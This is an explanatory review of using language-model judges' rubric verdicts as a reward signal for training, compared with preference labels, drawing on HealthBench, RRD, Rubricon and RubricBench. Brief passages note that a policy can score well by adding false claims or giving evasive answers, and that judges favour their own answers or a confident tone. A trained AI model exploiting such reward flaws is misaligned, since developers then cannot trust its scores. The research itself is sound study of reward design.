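# Rubric verdicts from language-model judges as a training signal for reward models, compared with overall preference labels

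## Preference labels, overall scores and rubric verdicts

A reward model gives a numerical score to each answer a language model writes. During training, an algorithm uses these scores to adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores replace human judgement on far more answers than people could read, so errors in the scores lead to errors in what the language model learns.

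The established way to train a reward model is on preference labels, each of which records that one of two answers to the same prompt is better overall. Since about 2025, developers have also made wide use of rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and its verdicts become the training signal. Several verdicts may be more informative than one label, but whether they make a better signal depends on how good the rubric is, how often the verdicts are wrong, and how a language model's answers change once it is trained against them.

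### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way of training on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, the policy, which is the language model in training, writes answers to many prompts, and developers use the reward model's scores to update it.

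Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this procedure at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the first step. For the second, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The third step used 31,000 further prompts without human labels. It also penalized the policy for drifting from its starting model. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data, and a policy that drifts far enough will produce high-scoring answers that nobody would want.

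To get from "A is better than B" to a number for each answer, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training minimises the loss −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), summed over the labelled pairs. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 and the scores hardly change. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the update moves the scores towards the right order with a gradient about seven times as large.

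The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. The answer may be excellent or merely less bad than the other answers, and a 3 on a medical question need not indicate the same quality as a 3 on a poem.

Preference labels also omit the reasons for the preference. The reward model has to learn from thousands of pairs which features of an answer go with being preferred. These may include accuracy, but also length and formatting. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe counts overfitting to such surface traits among the main weaknesses of the approach. Some developers have tried to get more information from each comparison by recording how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert reports that Meta included this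 margin in the loss for Llama 2 but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by labellers whose data was not used to train them, which is close to the contractors' rate of agreement.

Developers now have several algorithms for the final step. One of them, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rates each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, usually divided by the group's spread. GRPO therefore needs no critic, an extra model that is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when every answer in the group succeeds or every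 answer fails, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) can serve as the score of an answer y in the Bradley-Terry formula. Here π(y) is the probability the policy gives to y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to that copy. Training on preference pairs then directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

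### Judges, rubrics and verdicts

Preference labels can come from people or from a judge, which is a language model that developers prompt, or specially train, to evaluate answers. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge sees a question and two answers, is told to weigh factors such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and must reply A, B or tie. A judge can also see just one answer and give it an overall score, which is a single number on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In both cases, developers may give the judge a reference answer for comparison.

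Labels from language models are attractive because they are cheap. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of a label from a strong language model at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and machine labels as less noisy but more biased. Noise averages out over a large dataset, but bias remains and the reward model learns it.

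Comparing rubric verdicts with preference labels is different from comparing language-model judges with human judges, because the same judge can produce a preference, an overall score or a set of rubric verdicts. An experiment that compares a language model's rubric verdicts with human preference labels changes both the judge and the type of judgment. A fair test of the rubric keeps the judge fixed.

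A rubric consists of criteria, each usually with a weight for its importance. The judge's decision on whether an answer meets one criterion is a verdict, either yes or no or a probability of yes. (When all the items are yes/no, people often call the rubric a checklist.) The simplest way to get one number out of the verdicts is the weighted share of criteria met, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write as

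reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

with c = 1 for a criterion met, c = 0 for one not met, and w for the weights. If the rubric has a single item and a program can check it, say whether a sum comes out right, the formula reduces to the reward that developers already use for mathematics and code. Much of the interest in rubrics comes from there. Training against automatic checks has worked very well, and medical advice or a research summary has no such check.

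The best-known collection of rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well language models handle conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, reports that it has 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and 48,562 distinct criteria written by 262 physicians in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese counterpart to HealthBench. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest cover attention to context, communication and instruction following.

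Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public re-implementation, illustrates the scoring with the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants to start her on insulin and who fears needles and low blood sugar. Four criteria add points, including 7 for safety monitoring and 6 for addressing the fear of needles. Two subtract points, including 8 for made-up clinical information. The judge decides each criterion in a separate call, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. The sample answer earns 22 out of 22. If it had contained made-up clinical information, it would have scored 14 out of 22, or 0.64.

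Part of HealthBench also contains verdicts from physicians, which makes it valuable for checking judges. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 60,896 such verdicts on 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases, so breaking a judgement into small items does not by itself make it easy. This rate is lower than the disagreement among OpenAI's contractors over preferences, but the raw percentages are not comparable because chance agreement differs. The physicians marked 77% of verdicts as met, so two people ticking "met" at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a choice between two answers.

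### One pair of answers, recorded in different ways

Suppose the question from the woman with diabetes has a rubric of eight equally weighted criteria. Answer A is thorough and rather technical. Answer B is warm and easy to read, but it says little about safety and makes a false claim about insulin.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for starting insulin | met | met |
| Warning signs of low blood sugar | met | not met |
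| What to do when blood sugar falls | met | not met |
| When to measure blood sugar | met | not met |
| Reassurance about needles | not met | met |
| Decisions on dose left to the doctor | met | met |
| No invented medical facts | met | not met |
| Plain language | not met | met |
| Total | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

If the labeller cares most about safety, the preference label on this pair is "A is better". The label would be the same if A had met all eight criteria and B none, or if both answers were dangerous and A slightly less so. The training step then raises A's score as a whole and lowers B's, which also rewards A's technical wording and penalises B's plain language. Only other pairs in which plain answers win can correct this. A labeller who pictured a frightened patient might well choose B, and the two conflicting labels would not show that the labellers disagreed about priorities rather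 than facts.

A judge giving overall scores might award A a 7 and B a 5. The scores add the size of the gap between the answers and a rough measure of their quality, since neither is close to a 10, but they still don't include reasons. Nothing defines the difference between a 6 and a 7, and Wolfe notes that a judge may be biased towards certain numbers, for example by giving mostly 3s on a five-point scale. If A and B both received a 7, the scores would give the policy no information about which is better.

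The row of verdicts shows where the answers differ. A is ahead on three points of safety and on truthfulness, B is ahead on reassurance and readability, and they tie on the other two criteria. With equal weights, the rewards are 0.75 for A and 0.50 for B. A's reward means that it satisfies three quarters of the rubric's criteria, whereas a Bradley-Terry score has no meaning outside the comparison. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that adding up the verdicts gives a score and comparing the sums gives a preference. Nobody can recover the verdicts from the label "A is better".

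Rubric verdicts have gaps too. Nothing outside the eight criteria counts, so if the woman had mentioned a drug that interacts with insulin and neither answer had addressed it, the totals would be the same. Yes/no verdicts don't record degree, so a passing mention of shakiness and a careful account of the warning signs are both marked "met". With equal weights, B's false medical claim counts no more than A's jargon, which few doctors would accept. Adding up the verdicts also loses some of the detail, because 28 different patterns of verdicts on eight criteria produce a total of six.

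A false negative is a verdict that denies an answer a criterion it meets, and a false positive credits an answer with one it does not meet. One false negative on A and one false positive on B would tie the answers at five each. A single wrong preference label is worse because it reverses their order. Using several verdicts offers some protection against a reversal, provided their errors are independent. But the errors can share a cause. If a confident tone leads the judge to credit B with three safety points it lacks, B wins seven to six.

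### From written principles to rubric rewards

Written criteria entered this kind of training in 2022, first as lists of rules that applied to every prompt. Human raters checked answers from DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow against such a list. At the end of that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the raters for harmfulness with a language model and about ten principles. The model was given a harmful prompt, two answers and a principle, and picked the better answer. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then trained the policy against that reward model. Crowdworkers found the result less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels alone. In 2023, people marked separate kinds of error within an answer for work on fine-grained feedback. In 2025, HealthBench used criteria specific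 to each conversation, and a judge decided them one at a time, though only to test finished models. Later that year Gunjal and colleagues, among others, began to use rubrics written for each prompt as the reward in training.

Constitutional AI is more a forerunner of this work than an early example of it. Bai and colleagues valued its explicit principles, arguing that anyone can read a short list but nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels. However, the comparison still produced an overall preference between two answers, and the reward model was never trained on decisions about whether a single answer satisfied a single principle.

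### Three uses of the signal

The phrase "rubric-based reward" now covers arrangements that train different models on different data. In the most direct one, the judge checks each new answer against the rubric while the policy trains. The weighted sum of the verdicts is the reward, which an algorithm such as GRPO uses to update the policy. Answer A earns 0.75 and answer B 0.50. Nobody trains a reward model, so any error the judge makes immediately affects the policy's training. The judge also has to run throughout training. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt, so a rubric of eight criteria can require 128 verdicts each time a prompt comes up.

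A developer can instead use verdicts as labels for training a reward model. The pair above supplies 16 labelled examples, each made up of the question, an answer, a criterion and a yes or no. Xie and colleagues collect verdicts from GPT-4o and train a small classifier, on top of a much smaller language model, to reproduce them. The classifier then supplies the reward. It takes less compute to run than GPT-4o, but it can make mistakes of its own as well as repeat GPT-4o's. More crudely, a developer can keep only the order of the totals, six against four, and train a Bradley-Terry reward model or a DPO policy on the resulting preference. The rubric then helps to choose the label, but the label gives the model no more information than any other preference label would.

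Preference labels can also be used to train the model that writes the rubric or the judge that applies it. The system writes criteria for the diabetes question, checks A and B against them, and is rewarded if A scores higher, because the label marks A as the better answer. Developers like this method because large collections of preference labels already exist, while expert verdicts are scarce. Even OpenRubrics, a public dataset of prompts with detailed rubrics, records which of two answers is better but not which criteria each one meets, so Xie and colleagues had to add those labels themselves. However, the label can only be used to check the final order. A judge that credited A with reassurance about needles, which A never gives, would still put A first and be rewarded for it.

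## How the criteria are written

A judge can read an answer correctly and still return a misleading verdict because the criterion tests the wrong thing. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks what 120,000 will come to in savings over 30 years but doesn't mention an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and another assumes 3% and does the calculation. The second answer wins under a language model's rubric, which checks the arithmetic, but loses under the human rubric, which checks whether the answer points out that the rate is missing.

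### A single criterion

Suppose somebody writes this criterion for the woman with diabetes who fears needles and low blood sugar:

> Explains low blood sugar accurately and is reassuring.

An answer that lists the warning signs but ignores her fear of needles meets half of it, and a yes/no verdict has no room for half. "Accurately" leaves the judge to supply the medical facts. "Reassuring" could mean a kind tone or practical information about injections, and two judges may well read it differently. A repaired version has separate items:

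> - Names at least two early warning signs of low blood sugar, such as shakiness, sweating or confusion.
> - Advises taking about 15 grams of fast-acting sugar when blood sugar falls below 70 mg/dL.
> - Says that insulin needles are short and thin, or suggests a way to make injections easier.

Each item now has one requirement that a judge can check from the answer alone. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) give the judge only one criterion and one answer, without the user's question. Their guide to writing criteria therefore rejects an item that asks for the male lead of *Dune* unless the item also names Timothée Chalamet. The guide has a rule against joining requirements with "and", but it allows exceptions, such as an item that asks for both longitude and latitude, because a longitude is useless without its latitude. The instructions for expert writers in *Benchmarking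 Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) similarly require them to split compound items and include every necessary fact in the criterion.

A criterion also has to matter for the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate 574 human-written and 732 model-written criteria. It put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones in the lowest category, which covers irrelevant or invented requirements. A larger share of the model-written criteria were also rigid about wording or format (12.8% compared with 7.7%). Specific criteria are easier to judge, but one that requires a particular phrase or method will fail good answers that use a different one.

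Language-model judges can agree on a clearly worded criterion even if people don't care about it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

### The list as a whole

A rubric should be complete enough that any answer meeting all its criteria is a good one. The criteria also should not overlap. If a rubric contains both "names the warning signs of low blood sugar" and "describes the symptoms of hypoglycaemia", an answer that omits the symptoms loses points twice.

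Criteria can also fail to separate good answers from bad ones. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 12,920 criteria for 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, after showing it three strong answers to each. They then tested the criteria on answers from 16 models. They discarded criteria that every model passed or every model failed, criteria that the two best models failed and the worst passed, and criteria whose verdict changed when the same judge repeated the test. These filters removed 34.9% of the criteria and left 19 conversations with none. The average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking grew from 2.22 to 3.26 points. The larger gap doesn't necessarily make the ranking more accurate, because the rubric scores themselves determined which models counted as best and worst.

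*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) uses a check from educational testing. It adds decoys to the list of criteria, such as generic statements about quality or criteria from a neighbouring subject, and has a panel of simulated experts rate each item's relevance to the task. If the decoys score as well as the real criteria, high ratings are little evidence that the real ones are relevant.

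Weights should reflect how much an item matters. Tkachenko and colleagues use 5 for critical items, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones. Small weights for minor items also help because verdicts on them are less reliable. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges agreed on 74.2% of verdicts for nice-to-have criteria and on about 81% for more important ones.

The rubric also needs items for faults, or a policy can add false claims without lowering its score. These items are awkward to write because an evasive answer can pass them. An answer that only says "ask your doctor" earns the point for containing no invented medical facts. If the rubric instead subtracts points for the fault, as HealthBench does, an empty answer starts at zero, but the gap between any two answers stays the same. Evasive answers score below more informative ones only if the items that require content carry enough weight. Tkachenko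 and colleagues delete most "does not" items that an evasive answer could pass, and keep those that concern real safety risks or common, specific mistakes.

### Where the criteria come from

Expert rubrics are the usual standard of comparison, but they are expensive and have faults. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry part of ProfBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by professionals, because some criteria were vague and others were inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that the answers physicians wrote for HealthBench don't score highly on the physicians' rubrics. Either those answers omit things that other doctors consider necessary, or the rubrics include more than a good doctor would write.

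A language model can write the rubric instead, and the result depends heavily on what the model is given. If an expert has already answered the question, the model can turn that reference answer into criteria. The criteria then draw on expert knowledge, but they may also include the expert's incidental choices. Tkachenko and colleagues tried having a model compare other answers with an expert's and turn the differences into new criteria. They dropped this step because the new criteria penalised valid alternatives.

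A model that writes criteria from the prompt alone has to predict what answers will get wrong. If it is also shown several answers of varying quality, it can base the criteria on actual differences between them. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses the preferred and the rejected answer from preference data. *RubricRAG* (2026) instead shows the model human rubrics for similar questions. Tkachenko and colleagues saw no improvement from such examples, perhaps because what counts as a good answer varies so much between questions.

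### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write criteria from sample answers in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), starts with eight answers to the prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model uses the prompt and answers to propose a first list of criteria. A judge then checks the answers against each criterion.

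If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, RRD treats it as too broad, and the model writes two narrower ones. Most answers to the woman with diabetes would meet the criterion "names some warning signs of low blood sugar". The model might then propose "says that blood sugar can fall during sleep" and "says what to do if the signs appear while driving", which fewer answers would meet.

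New criteria must pass two filters. The first rejects a criterion if it favours an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. The second uses a language model to reject criteria that contradict an existing one or repeat at least 70% of its meaning. Splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On the benchmark JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

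Shen and colleagues justify the filters with a bound on the probability that the rubric puts two answers in the wrong order. In the simplest case, with equal weights and equally good criteria, it is

P(wrong order) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Here m is the number of criteria, μ is how far each one leans towards the better answer on average, σ² is the variance of its errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. If ρ is zero, every extra criterion with a positive μ lowers the bound. If ρ is 0.2, eight criteria are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones and twenty to 4.2, and adding more never takes the equivalent above five. A criterion that leans towards the worse answer has a negative μ and does harm, which is why the weak-model filter is used.

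The last step sets the weights so that correlated criteria count for less. RRD uses what Shen and colleagues call whitened uniform weights, which are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and **1** is a column of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. Their weights are in the ratio 0.75 : 0.75 : 1, so the correlated pair counts for 1.5 criteria instead of 2. Even a pair of exact duplicates would count for 1.4 criteria instead of 1, so the weights can't replace the overlap filter.

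Estimating Σ requires verdicts on many answers but no preference labels. However, the weights don't reflect how important each criterion is. Shen and colleagues defend this for open-ended tasks in which no single criterion dominates. It is hard to accept for medical advice, where one invented fact can matter more than everything else in the answer.

The rubrics were tested on 350 JudgeBench pairs, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on PPE, a collection of 10,200 human preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge picked the better answer.

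| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The largest gain is 17.7 points, for GPT-4o on JudgeBench. Showing the rubric writer sample answers added 11.2 points, splitting and filtering the criteria added 3.2, and weighting them added 3.3. In the other three columns, the judge did slightly worse with a rubric based on sample answers alone than with no rubric, and the gains came from splitting, filtering and weighting.

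The JudgeBench figure also depends on which model wrote the sample answers. Accuracy was 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone and 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone. A rubric writer given a stronger model's solution can put part of it into the criteria. For example, the final rubric for one multiple-choice law question includes the exception to the rules of evidence that one of the options describes. Some of the 17.7 points may therefore come from Gemini's solutions. The 6.6-point gain on PPE is better evidence that RRD brings a judge closer to people's preferences.

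Rubrics written from the prompt alone made both judges worse. Ties may explain part of this, because two answers often get the same total when the criteria are broad. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) concludes from findings like this that using a rubric below a certain quality is worse than using none.

For the training test, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 4,000 real user prompts and GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant skills, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 77.9% to 82.8% after training on RRD rubrics, and to 79.2% after training on simpler rubrics written with sample answers. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 67.0% to 71.1% with RRD rubrics and was 66.9% with the simpler ones. RRD also scored higher on the hard part of HealthBench. Both benchmarks score answers with criteria written for each prompt, which may favour models trained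 that way. Shen and colleagues also report that the training reward rose by up to 160% with RRD, compared with 10–20% for earlier kinds of rubric. This comparison is weak because the policy starts with a lower score on a stricter rubric and so has more room to improve.

RRD can also produce criteria that conflict with the prompt. One user wanted a sales email that was as short as possible. The first list had seven items, including a limit of 100 words. The final list had 30, including items that called for an analogy, a case study, statistics, a free audit and an account of the technology involved. One item still asked for brevity, but the word limit was gone, and no email could be short and meet most of the other criteria. Two of the items concerned search-engine rankings, a repeat that the overlap filter had missed. Shen and colleagues warn that the weak-model filter can discard good criteria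 when people prefer brevity, caution or a refusal, and they recommend switching it off in such cases.

### How far model-written rubrics fall short

RubricBench directly compares human-written rubrics with model-written ones, using 1,147 pairs of answers with human preference labels. Zhang and colleagues selected hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least 1.5 times as long as the better one. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two into a list of two to ten yes/no items.

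Seven language models then judged the pairs. They picked the better answer in 39–57% of cases without a rubric, 47–60% with a rubric they had written themselves, and 73–85% with the human rubric. Every judge, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubric than with its own.

The difference also appears when people do the judging, so weak judging doesn't explain it. On a sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's rubrics. Gemini as the judge was right 83% and 54% of the time, so people using its rubrics did worse than Gemini using the human ones.

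The main problem was the choice of criteria. Five ways of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. The matching was strict, so some of the unmatched criteria may still have been reasonable. Using more compute to sample 32 rubrics instead of 4 didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%, whereas increasing the number of human criteria from two to eight raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

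In one case, a user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human-written rubric required the answer to admit that this is unrealistic and to define what it would cover. The model-written rubric required particular programming tools and complete coverage, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query.

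On the RubricBench pairs, the models' own rubrics helped a little, whereas Shen and colleagues found that rubrics written from the prompt alone did harm. In RubricBench, the judge used the rubric to compare both answers side by side and had to choose one, while Shen and colleagues added up separate verdicts. The RubricBench pairs were also ones on which judges without a rubric are easily misled, so the gap of 22 to 28 points is probably larger than it would be on ordinary pairs.

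The rubric writers in this comparison saw only the prompt. Rubricon gives them more help. A model first reads the prompt and five answers from a strong model, then drafts five rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues score each criterion by its strong–weak edge, the share of strong-model answers that meet it minus the share of weak-model answers that do. They keep the draft with the highest average edge and improve it in two stages:

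- **Add.** The model takes useful items from the other four drafts and checks that the rubric covers every explicit request in the prompt. It then writes the worst answer it can that still passes the rubric, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric lists that answer's defects. It also writes an answer intended to be excellent, and the reviewer lists what is missing. The defects and omissions become new criteria.
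- **Prune.** The method deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive answer could pass.

One user asked about a friend who was struggling to breathe after eating peanuts. The Add stage introduced a criterion against stating with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written that it was anaphylaxis, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written that it could be. The criterion therefore put Gemini's answer ahead, although Claude's scored higher under the physicians' rubric. Pruning removed this criterion and six others. The rank correlation with the physicians' scores, across answers from eight models, then rose from 0.42 to 0.93.

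That case is unusually good. Across four benchmarks with expert rubrics, the average rank correlation was 0.364 for the selected draft, 0.428 after two rounds of adding and pruning criteria, and 0.393 for RRD. Two experts wouldn't rank eight answers identically, so the best achievable correlation is below 1, but 0.428 still leaves a lot of disagreement. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, since merging all five drafts gave 103 criteria and a correlation of 0.402, while Rubricon's rubrics averaged 32 criteria. On RubricBench, Rubricon was right on 59.8% of pairs and RRD on 58.7%, a difference within the margin of error. These figures leave out pairs with nearly equal scores, so they aren't strictly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, but they are far below what human rubrics achieve.

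Better rubrics also led to better training results. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and scored it on 500 others using the physicians' rubrics. The model scored 0.739 when trained with Rubricon's criteria and 0.708 when trained with RRD's. *RubricArmor* (2026), which improves rubrics through adversarial evolution, also reports gains in training, achieving the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure.

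Experts who only inspect model-written rubrics judge them more favourably. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five specialists rated generated rubrics for software agents between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 for relevance, lack of overlap and completeness, compared with 4.4 to 4.6 for expert-designed rubrics. The main weakness of the generated rubrics was in covering rare situations, such as a website that blocks automated visitors. These ratings are compatible with RubricBench, because a list can look sensible item by item and still lack the one criterion that decides between two answers.

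### The judgement behind the items and weights

One objection to rubrics is that they only relocate the subjective part of the evaluation, because someone still has to decide which criteria to include and how much each one counts. In the diabetes example, with every verdict unchanged, doubling the weights for reassurance about needles and for plain language eliminates answer A's lead of six points to four, and tripling them puts B ahead by eight to six.

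The savings question has the same problem. Some people would rather get an estimate that assumes 3% than be asked a question, so a rubric that accepts the estimate may reflect a different view of helpfulness as much as a failure to understand the task. Such differences may explain part of the gap between human and model-written rubrics, although RubricBench uses human labels to decide which view is correct.

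The objection is right about where the judgement goes, but people can see and correct that judgement in a rubric, unlike in a preference label. A nurse who thinks that frightened patients need reassurance first can find, dispute and change the weight a rubric gives to reassurance. The existing verdicts then give new rewards without anyone judging the answers again. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, which they say still takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

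However, the criteria are hard to review at the scale of training. At about 20 criteria per prompt, the 4,000 prompts in Shen and colleagues' experiment would have about 80,000 criteria, and nobody will read them all. People can instead check a sample of the rubrics, along with the instructions and filters that produced the rest.

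## How a judge decides one criterion, and how often it is wrong

The judge receives the criterion, the answer and an instruction. Tkachenko and colleagues use one of the shortest instructions, which tells the model that it is an expert judge and asks for the single word YES or NO. Suppose the criterion is "names at least two early warning signs of low blood sugar, such as shakiness, sweating or confusion", and the answer to the woman with diabetes contains the sentence "If you feel shaky or unwell, have something sweet." The correct verdict is NO, because "unwell" doesn't name a sign. A judge could easily return YES, since the answer has one sign, something that resembles a second, and sensible advice about sugar.

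Other developers give the judge more context and instructions. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), the prompt includes the whole conversation and tells the judge to answer yes only if the response meets every part of the criterion. Some prompts also allow "cannot assess". In HealthBench, the judge doesn't see how many points a criterion carries. For criteria that describe a fault, "met" means that the response has the fault, so a judge that takes "met" as praise gets those verdicts backwards.

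### One criterion per call or the whole rubric at once

A judge can decide each criterion in a separate call or read the whole rubric and return a list of verdicts. Separate calls cost more because each one repeats the question and the answer. The difference can be modest for short rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive language models both ways on rubrics of up to about ten criteria. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

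Paying extra to judge each criterion in a separate call can improve accuracy. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole checklist in one call, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%.

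The way Pan and colleagues built the test probably exaggerates this gap. They first had four models judge whole checklists and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, so the test consists of criteria that are hard to judge as part of a whole checklist. For more than half of them, the label counted as correct is the verdict the same four models agreed on when they judged one criterion at a time.

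Results are more mixed when judges' verdicts are compared with human labels. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on research reports and on records of coding agents at work. Judging several criteria in one call had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy for the reports, which average about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). On the coding records, which average 49,000 tokens, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. In a long record, the evidence for each criterion may be in a different place, and the judge has to find all of it in one pass.

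Whole-rubric judging also risks a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. Psychologists have documented this in human raters since 1920. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 language models that marked separate traits of school essays, using the correlation that remained between the trait marks after allowing for the essay's overall quality. The models showed a halo effect, but a smaller one than the human raters did. On one set of essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for the models, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. These were graded marks, and the results may differ for yes/no verdicts.

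Judging each criterion in a separate call doesn't remove every bias. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured their own answers slightly more when they saw one criterion at a time. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure.

### Forms of verdict

A judge usually writes yes or no, with or without reasoning first. In Pan and colleagues' test, asking for reasoning first raised balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 points in both modes. Reasoning has a less consistent effect on whether a judge repeats its verdicts. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had a judge check 400 code changes five times, and its verdicts varied less without reasoning than with a medium amount. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found the opposite with exam answers. The typical variation between repeated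 marks from GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 8% of full marks at low reasoning effort to 4% at high effort.

A developer can also ask the same judge several times and take the average or the majority. This helps only where the judge is usually right. If it recognises a met criterion 70% of the time, and its attempts are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If it recognises the criterion only 20% of the time, the majority is right 6% of the time. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes gave most of the benefit, and that voting helped more on coding than on research reports. The errors that remain after that are mostly ones the judge makes consistently.

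A judge can return the probability of "yes" instead of a word. Rao and Callison-Burch studied two models built for this, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which they call decision models. Both read the whole rubric and return a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any text. Jev judged 5,003 answer–criterion pairs for six cents, while the three language models it was compared with cost 29, 66 and 325 times as much. In 27 accuracy comparisons with those models, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four.

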